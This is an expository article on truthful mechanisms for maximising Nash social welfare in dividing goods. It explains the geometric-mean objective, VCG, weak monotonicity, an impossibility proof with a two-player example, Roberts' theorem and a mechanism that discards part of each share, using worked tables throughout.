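# Truthful mechanisms for maximising Nash social welfare: why standard designs fail and what can replace them

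## Nash social welfare, truthful mechanisms and payments

Nash social welfare (NSW) measures how well a division of goods serves the people who share them, by taking the geometric mean of what each person's share is worth to her. It favours divisions that give goods to people who value them without leaving anybody far behind. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose 1950 theory of bargaining maximised a similar product. To maximise NSW, an organiser has to know what the goods are worth to each person, and usually only the people themselves know this. Mechanism design, a field of economics and computer science, studies procedures for choosing an outcome from people's own reports when they may gain by misreporting.

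### Players, goods and valuations

The model has n players and m goods. Several players can share a divisible good, such as land or processor time, in fractions that add up to one. An indivisible good, such as a painting, goes to a single player. An allocation specifies the bundle that each player receives. A player's valuation v assigns a non-negative number v(S) to every bundle S, with zero for the empty bundle. Adding a good to a bundle never lowers its value.

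The simplest valuations are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods, and half of a divisible good is worth half as much as the whole. An additive valuation takes only m numbers to specify, one for each good. Spliddit, a not-for-profit website for fair division, relied on this when it asked users to spread 1,000 points over the goods. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) consider additivity indispensable in practice for this reason.

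Additive valuations can't represent goods that replace one another, such as a second umbrella that adds little to the first. Subadditive valuations can, since they require only that v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for any two bundles S and T. They include submodular valuations, under which a good adds less the more the player already holds, and XOS valuations. *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees* (Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák, 2026) defines an XOS valuation as the highest of several additive valuations. For example, a player might have a few alternative plans, each giving every good a value, and value a bundle by the plan that gives it the highest total. Goods that are worth more together than separately fall outside the subadditive class. The extreme case is the single-minded player. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes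 this player as valuing one particular set of goods at some amount and anything that lacks part of it at zero, as a buyer would value a pair of shoes.

### The geometric mean

If player i receives the bundle Aᵢ and values it at vᵢ(Aᵢ), then

NSW = (v₁(A₁) × v₂(A₂) × … × vₙ(Aₙ))^(1/n).

The root does not affect which allocation comes out on top, so maximising NSW amounts to maximising the product of the values, or the sum of their logarithms. It matters when one measures a shortfall. If every player gets half of what the best allocation would have given her, the product drops by a factor of 2ⁿ but NSW drops by a factor of 2, however many players there are. The approximation ratio of a procedure is the maximum NSW divided by the NSW that the procedure achieves, in the worst case over all valuations. A ratio of 1 is perfect and larger ratios are worse. (Some of the literature uses the inverse;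 what Ron and colleagues would write as a 1/2-approximation is a ratio of 2.)

Two other objectives are useful for comparison: the sum of the values, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and the minimum value, associated with John Rawls. Suppose Carol and Dan have to divide a desk, a lamp and a rug, and both have additive valuations. Carol values the three at 4, 3 and 1, and Dan values them at 12, 8 and 8.

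| Carol receives | Carol's value | Dan's value | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| rug | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| lamp | 3 | 20 | 23 | 3 | 60 |
| desk | 4 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 64 |
| lamp and rug | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 48 |
| desk and rug | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 40 |
| desk and lamp | 7 | 8 | 15 | 7 | 56 |
| everything | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is highest when Dan takes everything. The minimum is highest when Carol gets both the desk and the lamp, which lowers Dan's value by 20 units and raises hers by 7. The product is highest when Carol gets the desk and Dan gets the rest. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2022) places these objectives in the family of power means, ((1/n) Σ vᵢᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p = 1 gives the average, p → −∞ gives the minimum, and NSW is the limit as p goes to zero.

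If Dan states his values in a unit four times as large, his numbers become 3, 2 and 2. Every product in the table shrinks by a factor of four, and the desk still goes to Carol. The other two objectives now choose differently. The sum is largest when Carol gets the desk and the lamp (7 + 2 = 9), and the minimum is largest when she gets only the desk (4 each). In general, multiplying one player's valuation by a positive constant c multiplies the NSW of every allocation by the same c^(1/n), so their order stays the same. An organiser who maximises NSW therefore never has to decide whether Dan really gets more out of furniture than Carol does or merely uses bigger numbers.

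The product is zero whenever one player's value is zero, however well everyone else does. An allocation of indivisible goods that leaves one player empty-handed therefore scores no better than allocating nothing, and its approximation ratio is infinite if some other allocation would have given everyone positive value. If there are fewer goods than players, every allocation scores zero, so the objective alone can't distinguish between them. Caragiannis and colleagues handle that case by finding a largest group of players who can all receive positive value at once, then maximising the product within that group.

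Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected to how much weight the product gives to small gains by people whose welfare is near zero. Raising one person's welfare from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, which outweighs someone else's fall from 1,000 to 501, though the gain may be hardly perceptible and the loss enormous. Brânzei and colleagues see much the same property as a merit. If switching to an allocation with lower NSW would multiply one player's value by q, it must cut the product of the others' values by more than a factor of q, and players with little are usually the ones whose value is easiest to multiply. Ng's objection is strongest when welfare levels mean the same thing for different people. They often don't when goods are being divided. With a different unit for each person, 0.001 and 1,000 could both become 1, so only proportional gains and losses can be compared.

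### From bargaining to fair division

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain from an agreement. He set each person's utility to zero if they reach no agreement and left its scale arbitrary. He also let them agree on lotteries, which makes the set of attainable utility pairs convex. He required a solution to meet three conditions. No attainable pair may be better for both people than the solution. If the set of attainable pairs is symmetric, the two people must get equal utility. If the solution for a set of pairs lies in a smaller set inside it, it must also be the solution for the smaller set, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

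Only the pair with the highest product u₁u₂ meets all of them. The proof rescales the two utilities so that this pair becomes (1, 1). No attainable pair then has a sum above 2. If one did, every point on the line segment between it and (1, 1) would be attainable, and points close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The first two conditions make (1, 1) the solution for the square, and since (1, 1) also belongs to the original set, independence makes it the solution there too.

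Nash illustrated his solution with a barter problem with additive values. Bill owns five goods and Jack four, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. In this example, the product multiplies each person's gain over no agreement. When players divide goods that none of them owns yet, the natural zero point is receiving nothing.

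Independence of irrelevant alternatives has attracted criticism for decades, as Nakamura (2025) notes in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* before studying a weaker version. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of axioms leads to a unique solution other than Nash's. So Nash's 1950 axioms do not by themselves make the product the only reasonable compromise. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived the product from a separate set of axioms, as a welfare function for a whole society. For dividing goods, though, the more persuasive arguments for the product are probably about envy.

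When goods are divisible and valuations are additive, the allocations that maximise NSW are exactly those that a market with equal incomes can produce. Caragiannis and colleagues start from this result in their work on indivisible goods. In an example with two divisible goods, Alice values them at 3 and 2, Bob values them at 5 and 4, and each has one unit of token money. Their purchases exactly use up the goods when the first is priced at 10/9 and the second at 8/9. Alice gets more value per token from the first good, so she spends everything on it and buys nine tenths of it. Bob gets equal value per token from either good, and buys the remaining tenth of the first and all of the second. Alice's share is worth 2.7 to her and Bob's is worth 4.5 to him. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle with the same budget. The product of their values is 12.15, the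 highest that any division of these goods can reach.

With indivisible goods, the market prices may not exist and envy may be unavoidable, as when two people want the same painting. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore ask for envy-freeness up to one good, meaning that if one player envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. They prove that for additive valuations, every allocation with maximum NSW has this property and is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation makes one player better off without making another worse off.

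The proof of the first part moves one good. Suppose the maximum NSW is positive, and that a player with valuation v and bundle A envies a player with valuation w and bundle B even after the removal of any one good from B. Among the goods in B that the envious player values, pick the good g with the smallest ratio w(g)/v(g). That smallest ratio is at most the ratio for the whole bundle, w(B)/v(B). The persistent envy means that v(A) + v(g) < v(B). Multiplying the two inequalities and rearranging gives

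w(g) × (v(A) + v(g)) < v(g) × w(B).

If g is given to the envious player, the product of the two players' values becomes (v(A) + v(g)) × (w(B) − w(g)), which exceeds v(A) × w(B) by the inequality just derived. This contradicts the assumption that the original allocation maximised NSW.

Other methods do worse on this test. Caragiannis and colleagues give examples in which maximising the sum or the minimum of the players' values leaves one player envying another even after any one good is removed from the other's bundle. Letting the players pick goods in turn guarantees envy-freeness up to one good, but it can miss trades that would benefit everyone. In January 2016 a Spliddit user complained that the site's earlier algorithm had split five equally valued goods among three people as three, one and one. Maximising the product gives two, two and one, and Spliddit switched to it that May. The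 guarantee depends on the valuations, however. When they are subadditive, sometimes no allocation is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good.

### Truthful mechanisms and the menus they imply

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knew the other's tastes. Without that assumption, maximising NSW on the basis of reports can give people a reason to lie. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same values as before, but the two goods are indivisible. Giving Alice the first good and Bob the second yields a product of 3 × 4 = 12, while the opposite split yields 2 × 5 = 10, so Bob receives the good that he values at 4. If he reports 5 and 1 instead of 5 and 4, the two products become 3 and 10, and he receives the good that he values at 5. He gains by distorting the ratio between his values; doubling both would not have helped, because scaling one person's values does not change which allocation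 maximises NSW.

Payments are the usual remedy. A mechanism in the standard sense consists of a rule f, which turns the reported valuations into an outcome, and a payment pᵢ for each player. Player i's profit is her value for the outcome minus what she pays:

profit = vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ),

where v₋ᵢ stands for the reports of all the others. The mechanism is truthful if, for every vᵢ, every possible false report and every v₋ᵢ, reporting vᵢ gives player i at least as much profit as the false report does. She then has no reason to guess what others will say. This is the fixed-payment model, in contrast to the percentage fees that Dobzinski and colleagues propose, under which a player pays a fraction of the value she actually obtains. In either model NSW counts the players' values for the goods and leaves their payments aside.

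The classic truthful mechanism sells a single good to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. A player's bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she would pay if she won. She therefore does best by winning exactly when that price is below her value, and bidding her true value achieves this.

Nisan, in a textbook introduction to the field, shows that every truthful mechanism has this structure. Fix the reports of everyone except player i. Then two things must hold:

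- Her payment depends only on the outcome. If two different reports led to the same outcome at different payments, a player whose true valuation called for the dearer report would submit the cheaper one.
- Among all the outcomes that she could bring about by some report, the mechanism picks one that maximises her value minus its price. Otherwise she would submit whatever report led to a better one.

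Conversely, any mechanism that meets both conditions is truthful. This result is known as the taxation principle, and Ron and colleagues trace it to papers by Peter Hammond in 1979 and Roger Guesnerie in 1981. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016) describes each player as being "presented with a menu" that has a price for every bundle. The other players' reports determine the prices, and the player gets the bundle she likes best at those prices. A designer who wants high NSW can steer the outcome only through the prices, and has to set each player's prices without using her own report.

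### The VCG mechanism

For one objective, the sum of the values, suitable prices always exist. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973, chooses an outcome a that maximises the sum of the reported values. Write W₋ᵢ(a) for the part of that sum that belongs to players other than i, and let b be the outcome that would be best for those others alone. Player i pays

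pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(b) − W₋ᵢ(a),

which is the loss that her presence causes them. The second-price auction is the special case with one good: without the winner, the runner-up would have had it.

Player i's profit is vᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a) − W₋ᵢ(b). Her report does not affect the last term. The first two terms add her true value to the others' reported values, and the mechanism maximises this sum if she reports honestly. A false report cannot raise the sum, so the mechanism is truthful. With non-negative valuations, honest players also never make a loss, and the mechanism never pays anybody. Nisan also shows that if the possible valuations form a connected set, any other truthful mechanism that maximises the sum of values can differ from this one only by adding to each player's payment an amount that her own report does not affect.

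In the earlier example, Alice values two indivisible goods at 3 and 2, and Bob values them at 5 and 4. Bob values each good more, so VCG gives him both, for a sum of 9. Without him, Alice would get both goods, worth 5 to her, so he pays 5 and keeps a profit of 4. Alice pays nothing. Dobzinski's formula for two players gives the complete menus by setting the price of each bundle to the other player's value for all the goods minus that player's value for the goods left over.

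| Bundle | Bob's value | Bob's price | Bob's profit | Alice's value | Alice's price | Alice's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first good | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 − 4 = 5 | −2 |
| second good | 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 | −2 |
| both goods | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | −4 |

Both players get the best item on their menus, but the resulting NSW is zero. Giving Alice the first good and Bob the second would have produced values of 3 and 4, for an NSW of √12 ≈ 3.46. The approximation ratio of VCG is therefore infinite, even in this small example.

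Part of the problem is that money makes the scale of a player's values matter, while NSW ignores it. If Alice's values were 9 and 6 instead of 3 and 2, VCG would give her both goods and leave Bob with nothing, but the allocation with the highest NSW would not change. When profit is value minus money, tripling all of a player's values triples what she would pay for any bundle, and a mechanism that sells from a menu of fixed prices will respond to that change. VCG is not designed to maximise NSW, so its score of zero does not rule out a better set of menus. For indivisible goods, however, no deterministic truthful mechanism with fixed payments can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum NSW, even for two players with additive valuations over two goods.

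## Why ordinary payments cannot achieve it for indivisible goods

A player facing fixed prices compares bundles by the difference in their values, so Bob will pay up to v(T) − v(S) to receive the bundle T instead of S. But maximising NSW depends on the ratios of values. Bob's values can change so that the difference between two bundles grows while their ratio falls sharply, and no truthful mechanism can then allocate according to the ratio.

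### Weak monotonicity

Fix the reports of the other players. Suppose that Bob receives the bundle S when he reports the valuation v, and a different bundle T when he reports v′. By the taxation principle, his own report does not affect the prices p(S) and p(T). Either valuation could be the true one. If it is v, honesty must leave him at least as well off as reporting v′, and the other way round if it is v′:

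v(S) − p(S) ≥ v(T) − p(T),

v′(T) − p(T) ≥ v′(S) − p(S).

Adding the two inequalities cancels both prices. Rearranging what remains gives

v′(T) − v(T) ≥ v′(S) − v(S).

This condition is called weak monotonicity. If a player's new report changes her outcome, the increase in her reported value for the new outcome must be at least as large as the increase for the old one. The condition does not involve prices, so showing that an allocation rule violates it is enough to prove that no payments can make the rule truthful, including payments from the organiser to the players.

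Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, use this derivation and then ask whether the converse holds, so that every weakly monotone rule has prices that make it truthful. It may not hold if a player has only a few possible valuations. Their counterexample has three outcomes, X, Y and Z, and a player with three possible valuations.

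| Valuation | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | 55 | 70 | X |
| v₂ | 0 | 60 | 85 | Y |
| v₃ | 0 | 40 | 75 | Z |

Every pair of rows satisfies weak monotonicity, but no prices make the rule truthful. If X is free, Y must cost at least 55, or a player with valuation v₁ would choose Y. Z must cost at least 25 more than Y, or a player with v₂ would choose Z. Z therefore costs at least 80, so a player with v₃, who values Z at only 75, would prefer X for free. This can't happen when the possible valuations form a convex set, as the additive ones do. Weak monotonicity is then sufficient for truthfulness as well as necessary, as *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) notes. An impossibility proof needs only the fact that weak monotonicity is necessary.

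Researchers developed this kind of proof largely on a scheduling problem, in which the owners of several machines privately know how long each task would take them and the organiser wants the last task to finish as early as possible. *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* (Mu'alem and Schapira, 2015) gives a short example with two machines and three tasks. Task 1 takes machine 1 an hour, task 2 takes machine 2 an hour, and task 3 takes either machine an hour. Task 1 on machine 2, or task 2 on machine 1, would take 100 hours. A sensible schedule gives each machine its own task and adds task 3 to one of them, say machine 2. If the owner of machine 1 then reports that task 1 takes no time and task 3 takes slightly more than an hour, moving task 3 to machine 1 would finish everything in little more than an hour instead of two. But the owner has raised his reported time for task 3, so weak monotonicity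 rules out giving it to him in response. No deterministic truthful mechanism can therefore guarantee a ratio better than 2.

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen, who introduced the scheduling problem, found a truthful mechanism whose approximation ratio with n machines is at most n. The proof of their conjecture established that no deterministic truthful mechanism can do better. For NSW, the ratio is unbounded even with two players.

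### Two players and two goods

Dobzinski and colleagues make the argument in a single footnote, which the following example illustrates with numbers. Alice and Bob have additive valuations over two indivisible goods, a and b. Alice values them at 1 and 100. Bob first values them at 100 and 1,000,000, and later at 100,000,000 and 101,000,000. Only two allocations give each player a good.

| Alice gets | Bob gets | Product with Bob's original values | Product with Bob's new values |
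|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 | 1 × 101,000,000 = 101,000,000 |
| b | a | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 100 × 100,000,000 = 10,000,000,000 |

Suppose a deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees a ratio below 9.9. With Bob's original values, it must give a to Alice and b to Bob. Swapping the goods would divide the product of their values by 100 and NSW by 10, and any other allocation would leave one of them with nothing.

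Now Bob's values change while Alice's report stays the same. His value for a rises by 99,999,900 and his value for b by 100,000,000. Weak monotonicity requires that his value for whatever he now receives has risen by at least as much as his value for b. This rules out giving him nothing or only a, whose value rose by 100 too little. He could receive both goods, but then Alice would have nothing and NSW would be zero. So Bob keeps b, and the product of their values is at most 101,000,000. Swapping the goods would make the product about 99 times larger, so the NSW ratio is √99.01 ≈ 9.95 and the mechanism fails to meet its guarantee.

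The conflict also appears in Bob's menu. For him to choose b over a at his original values, b may cost at most 999,900 more than a. For him to choose a over b at his new values, b must cost at least 1,000,000 more. Alice's report determines both prices and has not changed, so the price difference must stay the same and cannot meet both conditions. Bob's value for b has gone from 10,000 times his value for a to only 1.01 times, so maximising NSW now gives b to Alice, who still values it a hundred times as much as a.

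To get larger gaps, replace 100 by any number x > 1. Alice values the goods at 1 and x, and Bob values them at x and x³. Giving b to Bob yields a product of x³ and giving it to Alice yields x², so a mechanism with a ratio below √x must choose the former. Bob's values then become t and t + x³. His value for b has risen by t and his value for a by only t − x, so he keeps b. The approximation ratio is now at least

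√(x·t / (t + x³)).

Dobzinski and colleagues make a small slip in requiring only that t be much larger than x. If t = x², the swapped allocation has the smaller product, so there is no gap. At t = x³ the two products differ by a factor of x/2, and they approach the full factor of x only when t is much larger than x³. The result stands because t can be that large. Setting t = x⁴, as in the example with x = 100, gives a ratio of at least x/√(x + 1). Choosing x = r² + 1 rules out a guarantee of any given r, since √x and x/√(x + 1) are then both larger than r.

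| x | Alice's values | Bob's original values | Bob's new values | Guarantees ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 16 and 24 | below 1.15 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 4 and 64 | 256 and 320 | below 1.78 |
| 10 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1,000 | 10,000 and 11,000 | below 3.01 |
| 100 | 1 and 100 | 100 and 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 and 101,000,000 | below 9.95 |

Exact maximisation fails even when no value exceeds 24. Producing a gap of ten by this method requires values spread over eight orders of magnitude. The example is therefore less of a concern for an organiser who knows in advance that all values lie in a narrow range, though other examples could be worse within that range.

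The proof only requires that Bob can misreport his values, so Alice's could be public knowledge. The impossibility holds even if the mechanism can throw goods away, subsidise the players and use unlimited computation. It also extends from additive valuations to submodular and subadditive ones, because both classes include additive valuations and a mechanism for either would fail on the same example.

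The ratio is also unbounded for any larger number of players. We can add n − 2 players, each of whom values one extra good of her own at 1 and everything else at 0, while Alice and Bob value the extra goods at 0. Any allocation with positive NSW must give each new player her good, which leaves Alice and Bob with the original two-player problem. The products still differ by a factor of nearly x, but NSW is now the n-th root of the product, so the ratio grows like x^(1/n). Reaching a given ratio therefore requires more extreme values as n grows. With three players, a ratio of ten requires an x of about 1,000.

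The negative result is older. Nguyen and Rothe (2013), in *Envy-Ratio and Average-Nash Social Welfare Optimization in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, announced that for additive valuations no truthful mechanism can maximise the Nash product or its n-th root, or guarantee any constant fraction of either. Their two-page abstract contains no proofs, whereas a reader can check the footnote with Alice and Bob in a few minutes. The abstract seems to have had little influence on how people explain the result.

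### Mechanisms without money

A truthful mechanism without money is a fixed-payment mechanism in which every payment is zero, so the impossibility result also applies to it. In the example, Bob prefers b to a under both sets of values, so without prices he will submit whichever report gets him b.

Studies of fair division without money have reached similar conclusions for other standards of fairness, including the maximin share. A player's maximin share is the value she could secure by dividing all the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. According to *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026), no deterministic truthful mechanism that hands out all m goods can guarantee each of two players more than a fraction of order 1/m of her maximin share. The trivial procedure of letting one player pick a single good and giving the other all the rest does about as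 well.

Truthful mechanisms also cannot guarantee envy-freeness up to one good, which maximising NSW guarantees for additive valuations if everyone is honest. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) cites this 2017 result and James Schummer's 1996 result that the only mechanism both truthful and Pareto optimal is a serial dictatorship, in which players choose in a fixed order, each taking whatever she likes from what remains. If the first player values every good, she takes everything, and NSW is zero.

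Payments make many more rules truthful, and VCG is the prime example. But the Alice and Bob example shows that truthful mechanisms with payments cannot guarantee even a small fraction of the optimal NSW.

### Roberts' theorem

A theorem that Kevin Roberts published in 1979 suggests a deeper reason. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state it as follows. Take a finite set of at least three outcomes, and suppose that each player may assign any real numbers to them, positive or negative. Suppose also that each outcome is the choice for some combination of reports. If payments exist that make the rule truthful, then there are non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ, not all zero, and a constant c(o) for each outcome o, such that the rule always picks an outcome that maximises

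λ₁v₁(o) + λ₂v₂(o) + … + λₙvₙ(o) + c(o).

Such a rule is an affine maximiser. VCG is the case with equal weights and constants of zero. Conversely, when the weights are positive, payments like those of VCG make every affine maximiser truthful. In the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments*, player i receives the other players' weighted values plus the constant, all divided by her own weight λᵢ, and pays a sum that her report does not affect. The argument for VCG then applies to her profit multiplied by λᵢ.

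Roberts' proof has a reputation for being hard to understand. In *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, Dobzinski and Nisan call it somewhat "magical" and offer a new proof built from separate parts.

Maximising NSW is not of Roberts' form because it is scale-free without being dictatorial, and a scale-free affine maximiser must be dictatorial. A rule is scale-free if its choice never changes when a player multiplies all her values by a positive constant. If a player with a positive weight multiplies her values by a large enough constant, her term outweighs everything else in the sum, and an affine maximiser chooses her favourite outcome. If the rule is scale-free, it must have chosen that outcome before the scaling too. If two players with positive weights had different favourites, the rule would have to choose both, which is impossible. Hence only one player has any weight, and she is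 a dictator. Maximising NSW is not dictatorial, since it trades one player's proportional gain against another's.

Approximation does not offer a way out either. Let player i have positive weight. She values one outcome at 2 and another at 1, while player j values the same outcomes at 0.001 and 1. Once i's values are scaled up far enough, an affine maximiser picks the outcome that is nearly worthless to j, although the other has a product 500 times larger. Replacing 0.001 by smaller numbers makes the gap as wide as one likes. (With percentage fees, Dobzinski and colleagues show, weighted products take over the role that weighted sums have here.)

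The impossibility for goods does not follow directly from Roberts' theorem, because the theorem assumes that players can report negative values, for which NSW has no meaning. Mishra and Sen prove a version for rules that treat all outcomes symmetrically. If payments can make such a rule truthful, it must maximise a weighted sum of the players' values, even if players can only report values in an open interval, such as the positive numbers. Maximising NSW treats outcomes symmetrically but does not maximise a weighted sum, so no payments can make it truthful when players may attach arbitrary positive values to three or more outcomes.

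Dividing goods is different because the players' values are restricted. Alice cares only about her own bundle, so she is indifferent between allocations that give her the same one. She values a bundle at least as much as any part of it, and she values the empty bundle at zero. Each restriction rules out some possible reports, so a truthful mechanism has fewer inequalities to satisfy, and more rules may be truthful.

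When valuations are additive, a truthful rule need not be an affine maximiser. Suppose the organiser sells every good separately, giving the painting to Alice if her value for it exceeds the square of Bob's and to Bob otherwise. Alice's price is the square of Bob's value, and Bob's price is the square root of Alice's. Neither price depends on the buyer's own report, so the sale is truthful, but it does not maximise any weighted sum of the values plus constants. *A characterization of 2-player mechanisms for scheduling* (2008) shows that, under a technical condition, each group of tasks follows either an item-by-item rule of this type or an affine one. The theorem can also fail when values are bounded. Mishra and Sen give an example with two players and three outcomes, where all values lie between 0 and 1. Their rule usually maximises the sum of the values, with 1.5 subtracted for one particular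 outcome, but it makes an exception when the players disagree strongly about the other two. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, although it is not an affine maximiser.

For auctions in which players can attach values to whole bundles, something closer to Roberts' conclusion holds. Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan (2003), in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions*, proved that truthful mechanisms must be "almost affine maximizers" if they also satisfy a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. (This condition concerns how a mechanism responds to changed reports and differs from Nash's axiom of the same name.) With two players and a requirement to hand out all the goods, the extra condition can be assumed without loss of generality. In general, richer valuations leave fewer truthful mechanisms. The Alice and Bob example uses additive valuations, which are among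 the least rich, and Roberts' theorem is least reliable there. The theorem therefore makes the failure unsurprising, but proving it requires weak monotonicity.

### One prize and a known value for losing

The conflict between differences and ratios disappears if a player has only one private number. Suppose Alice and Bob each run a clinic, and an organiser has one scanner to assign. Everybody knows that without the scanner, Alice's clinic is worth 10 to her and Bob's is worth 100 to him. With the scanner, Alice's would be worth 40 to her and Bob's 250 to him, but these two values are private.

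Assigning the scanner to Alice gives a product of 40 × 100 = 4,000, and assigning it to Bob gives 10 × 250 = 2,500, so maximising NSW gives it to Alice. Maximising the sum of the values would instead give it to Bob, with 260 against 140. In general, let lᵢ be player i's known value if she loses and hᵢ her private value if she wins. If player i gets the prize, the product equals all the players' losing values multiplied together, times hᵢ/lᵢ. Maximising NSW therefore means giving the prize to the player with the largest hᵢ/lᵢ.

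This rule is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises her reported hᵢ still wins. She therefore has a lowest winning report, and she has no reason to lie if the price makes her indifferent between winning and losing when her true value equals that report. Alice wins if the scanner multiplies her value by at least 2.5, the factor by which it multiplies Bob's, so her lowest winning report is 25. At a price of 15 she would keep 25 − 15 = 10, the same as if she lost. A fee of 60 per cent would also work, since she would keep 40 per cent of 25, which is again 10.

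| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Value without the scanner | 10 | 100 |
| Value with the scanner | 40 | 250 |
| Lowest winning report | 25 | 400 |
| Fixed price of the scanner | 15 | 300 |
| Profit at that price | 25 | −50 |
| Percentage fee for the scanner | 60% | 75% |
| Profit at that fee | 16 | 62.5 |

In both payment models, Alice is better off winning the scanner than losing, which is worth 10 to her, and Bob is better off losing, which is worth 100 to him. Dobzinski and colleagues prove more generally that when each player can only win or lose, and losing has a fixed, known and positive value, fixed payments and percentage fees can each implement exactly the monotone rules.

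Losing must be worth more than zero, because otherwise every outcome has an NSW of zero. Percentage fees would also fail to discourage even a player with a tiny value from claiming a large one, since a player who gets nothing by losing would rather win at any fee below 100 per cent. An ordinary second-price auction handles this case.

The losing values also have to be public. Suppose they were private, with the same numbers as before. Alice's clinic is worth 1 without the scanner and 100 with it. Bob's is worth 100 without it and 1,000,000 with it, and later 100,000,000 and 101,000,000. This is the two-good example with losing in place of a and winning in place of b, so the same argument rules out any guarantee. Roberts' theorem would not apply here, because there are only two outcomes. When only hᵢ is private, raising it increases both the difference hᵢ − lᵢ and the ratio hᵢ/lᵢ. With a fixed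 price, the outcome still depends on the difference, but the difference and the ratio can no longer move in opposite directions.

*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods Among Strategic Agents* (Barman, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) describes another setting with one private number per player, this time with many goods. All players agree on a public value w(S) for each bundle S, as advertisers might agree on how many clicks a set of slots attracts, and player i's value is vᵢ × w(S), where vᵢ is private. The private factors multiply the NSW of every allocation equally, so the organiser can find the best partition from w alone, and NSW does not depend on who gets which bundle. The mechanism gives the more valuable bundles to the higher bidders, which also increases the sum of the values. This rule is monotone, so payments exist that make honest bidding optimal.

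### The premises of the impossibility

The proof with Alice and Bob depends on six assumptions, and each enters at an identifiable step.

- The mechanism is deterministic, so every pair of reports leads to one definite allocation. A fair coin toss between the two ways of giving each player one good would pick the better way half the time. For two goods its expected NSW is therefore at least half the maximum, without anyone reporting anything. Lotteries help far less in the scheduling problem, where Mu'alem and Schapira still prove a lower bound of 1.5 for two machines, against 2 without lotteries.
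- The goods are indivisible, which is why Bob can only keep b by keeping all of it. If the organiser could cut both goods in half, an equal split would give each player half of her value for everything and hence a ratio of at most 2.
- Valuations are rich enough for Bob's values for a and b to change independently. Simpler valuations do not always remove the problem, however: *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) finds that some loss remains for certain XOS valuations with yes-or-no marginal values.
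- Payments are fixed sums, so Bob's choice between two bundles depends on the difference between his values for them.
- Honesty has to be a dominant strategy. The inequalities behind weak monotonicity hold for each report of Alice's separately, and if honesty only had to be best for Bob on average over her possible values, they would hold only on average. When Mu'alem and Schapira relax the requirement in this way for deterministic scheduling, the lower bound they can prove drops from 2 to 1.2.
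- The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, including for values that someone has chosen to make the mechanism fail. For mechanisms without money, *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* asks whether they do as badly when the values are random.

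## Discarding part of each share: divisible goods without money

Splitting every divisible good equally among the players is truthful because no report affects the division. With two players, the approximation ratio is at most 2, but with n players it can reach n, as when each player values a different good and nothing else. A mechanism has to respond to the reports to keep the ratio from growing with the number of players. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) presents a truthful mechanism that keeps the ratio below 2.72 for any number of players. It uses no money, but discards part of what each player would otherwise receive.

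### Proportional fairness

An allocation x* is proportionally fair if no switch to another allocation x brings percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses:

Σᵢ (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(x*)) / vᵢ(x*) ≤ 0.

Frank Kelly introduced this criterion in 1997 for controlling congestion in computer networks, and it became the standard way to share bandwidth.

For additive valuations over divisible goods, the proportionally fair allocations are exactly those with the highest NSW. Let dᵢ be player i's proportional change in value when another allocation x replaces x*. Replacing a small fraction t of x* by x changes the product of the values by a factor of about 1 + t·Σdᵢ, so Σdᵢ cannot be positive if x* has the highest product. Conversely, log(1 + d) never exceeds d, so if Σdᵢ is at most zero, switching to x cannot raise the sum of the logarithms, and so cannot raise the product. Several allocations may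 tie for the highest product, but each player gets the same value in all of them.

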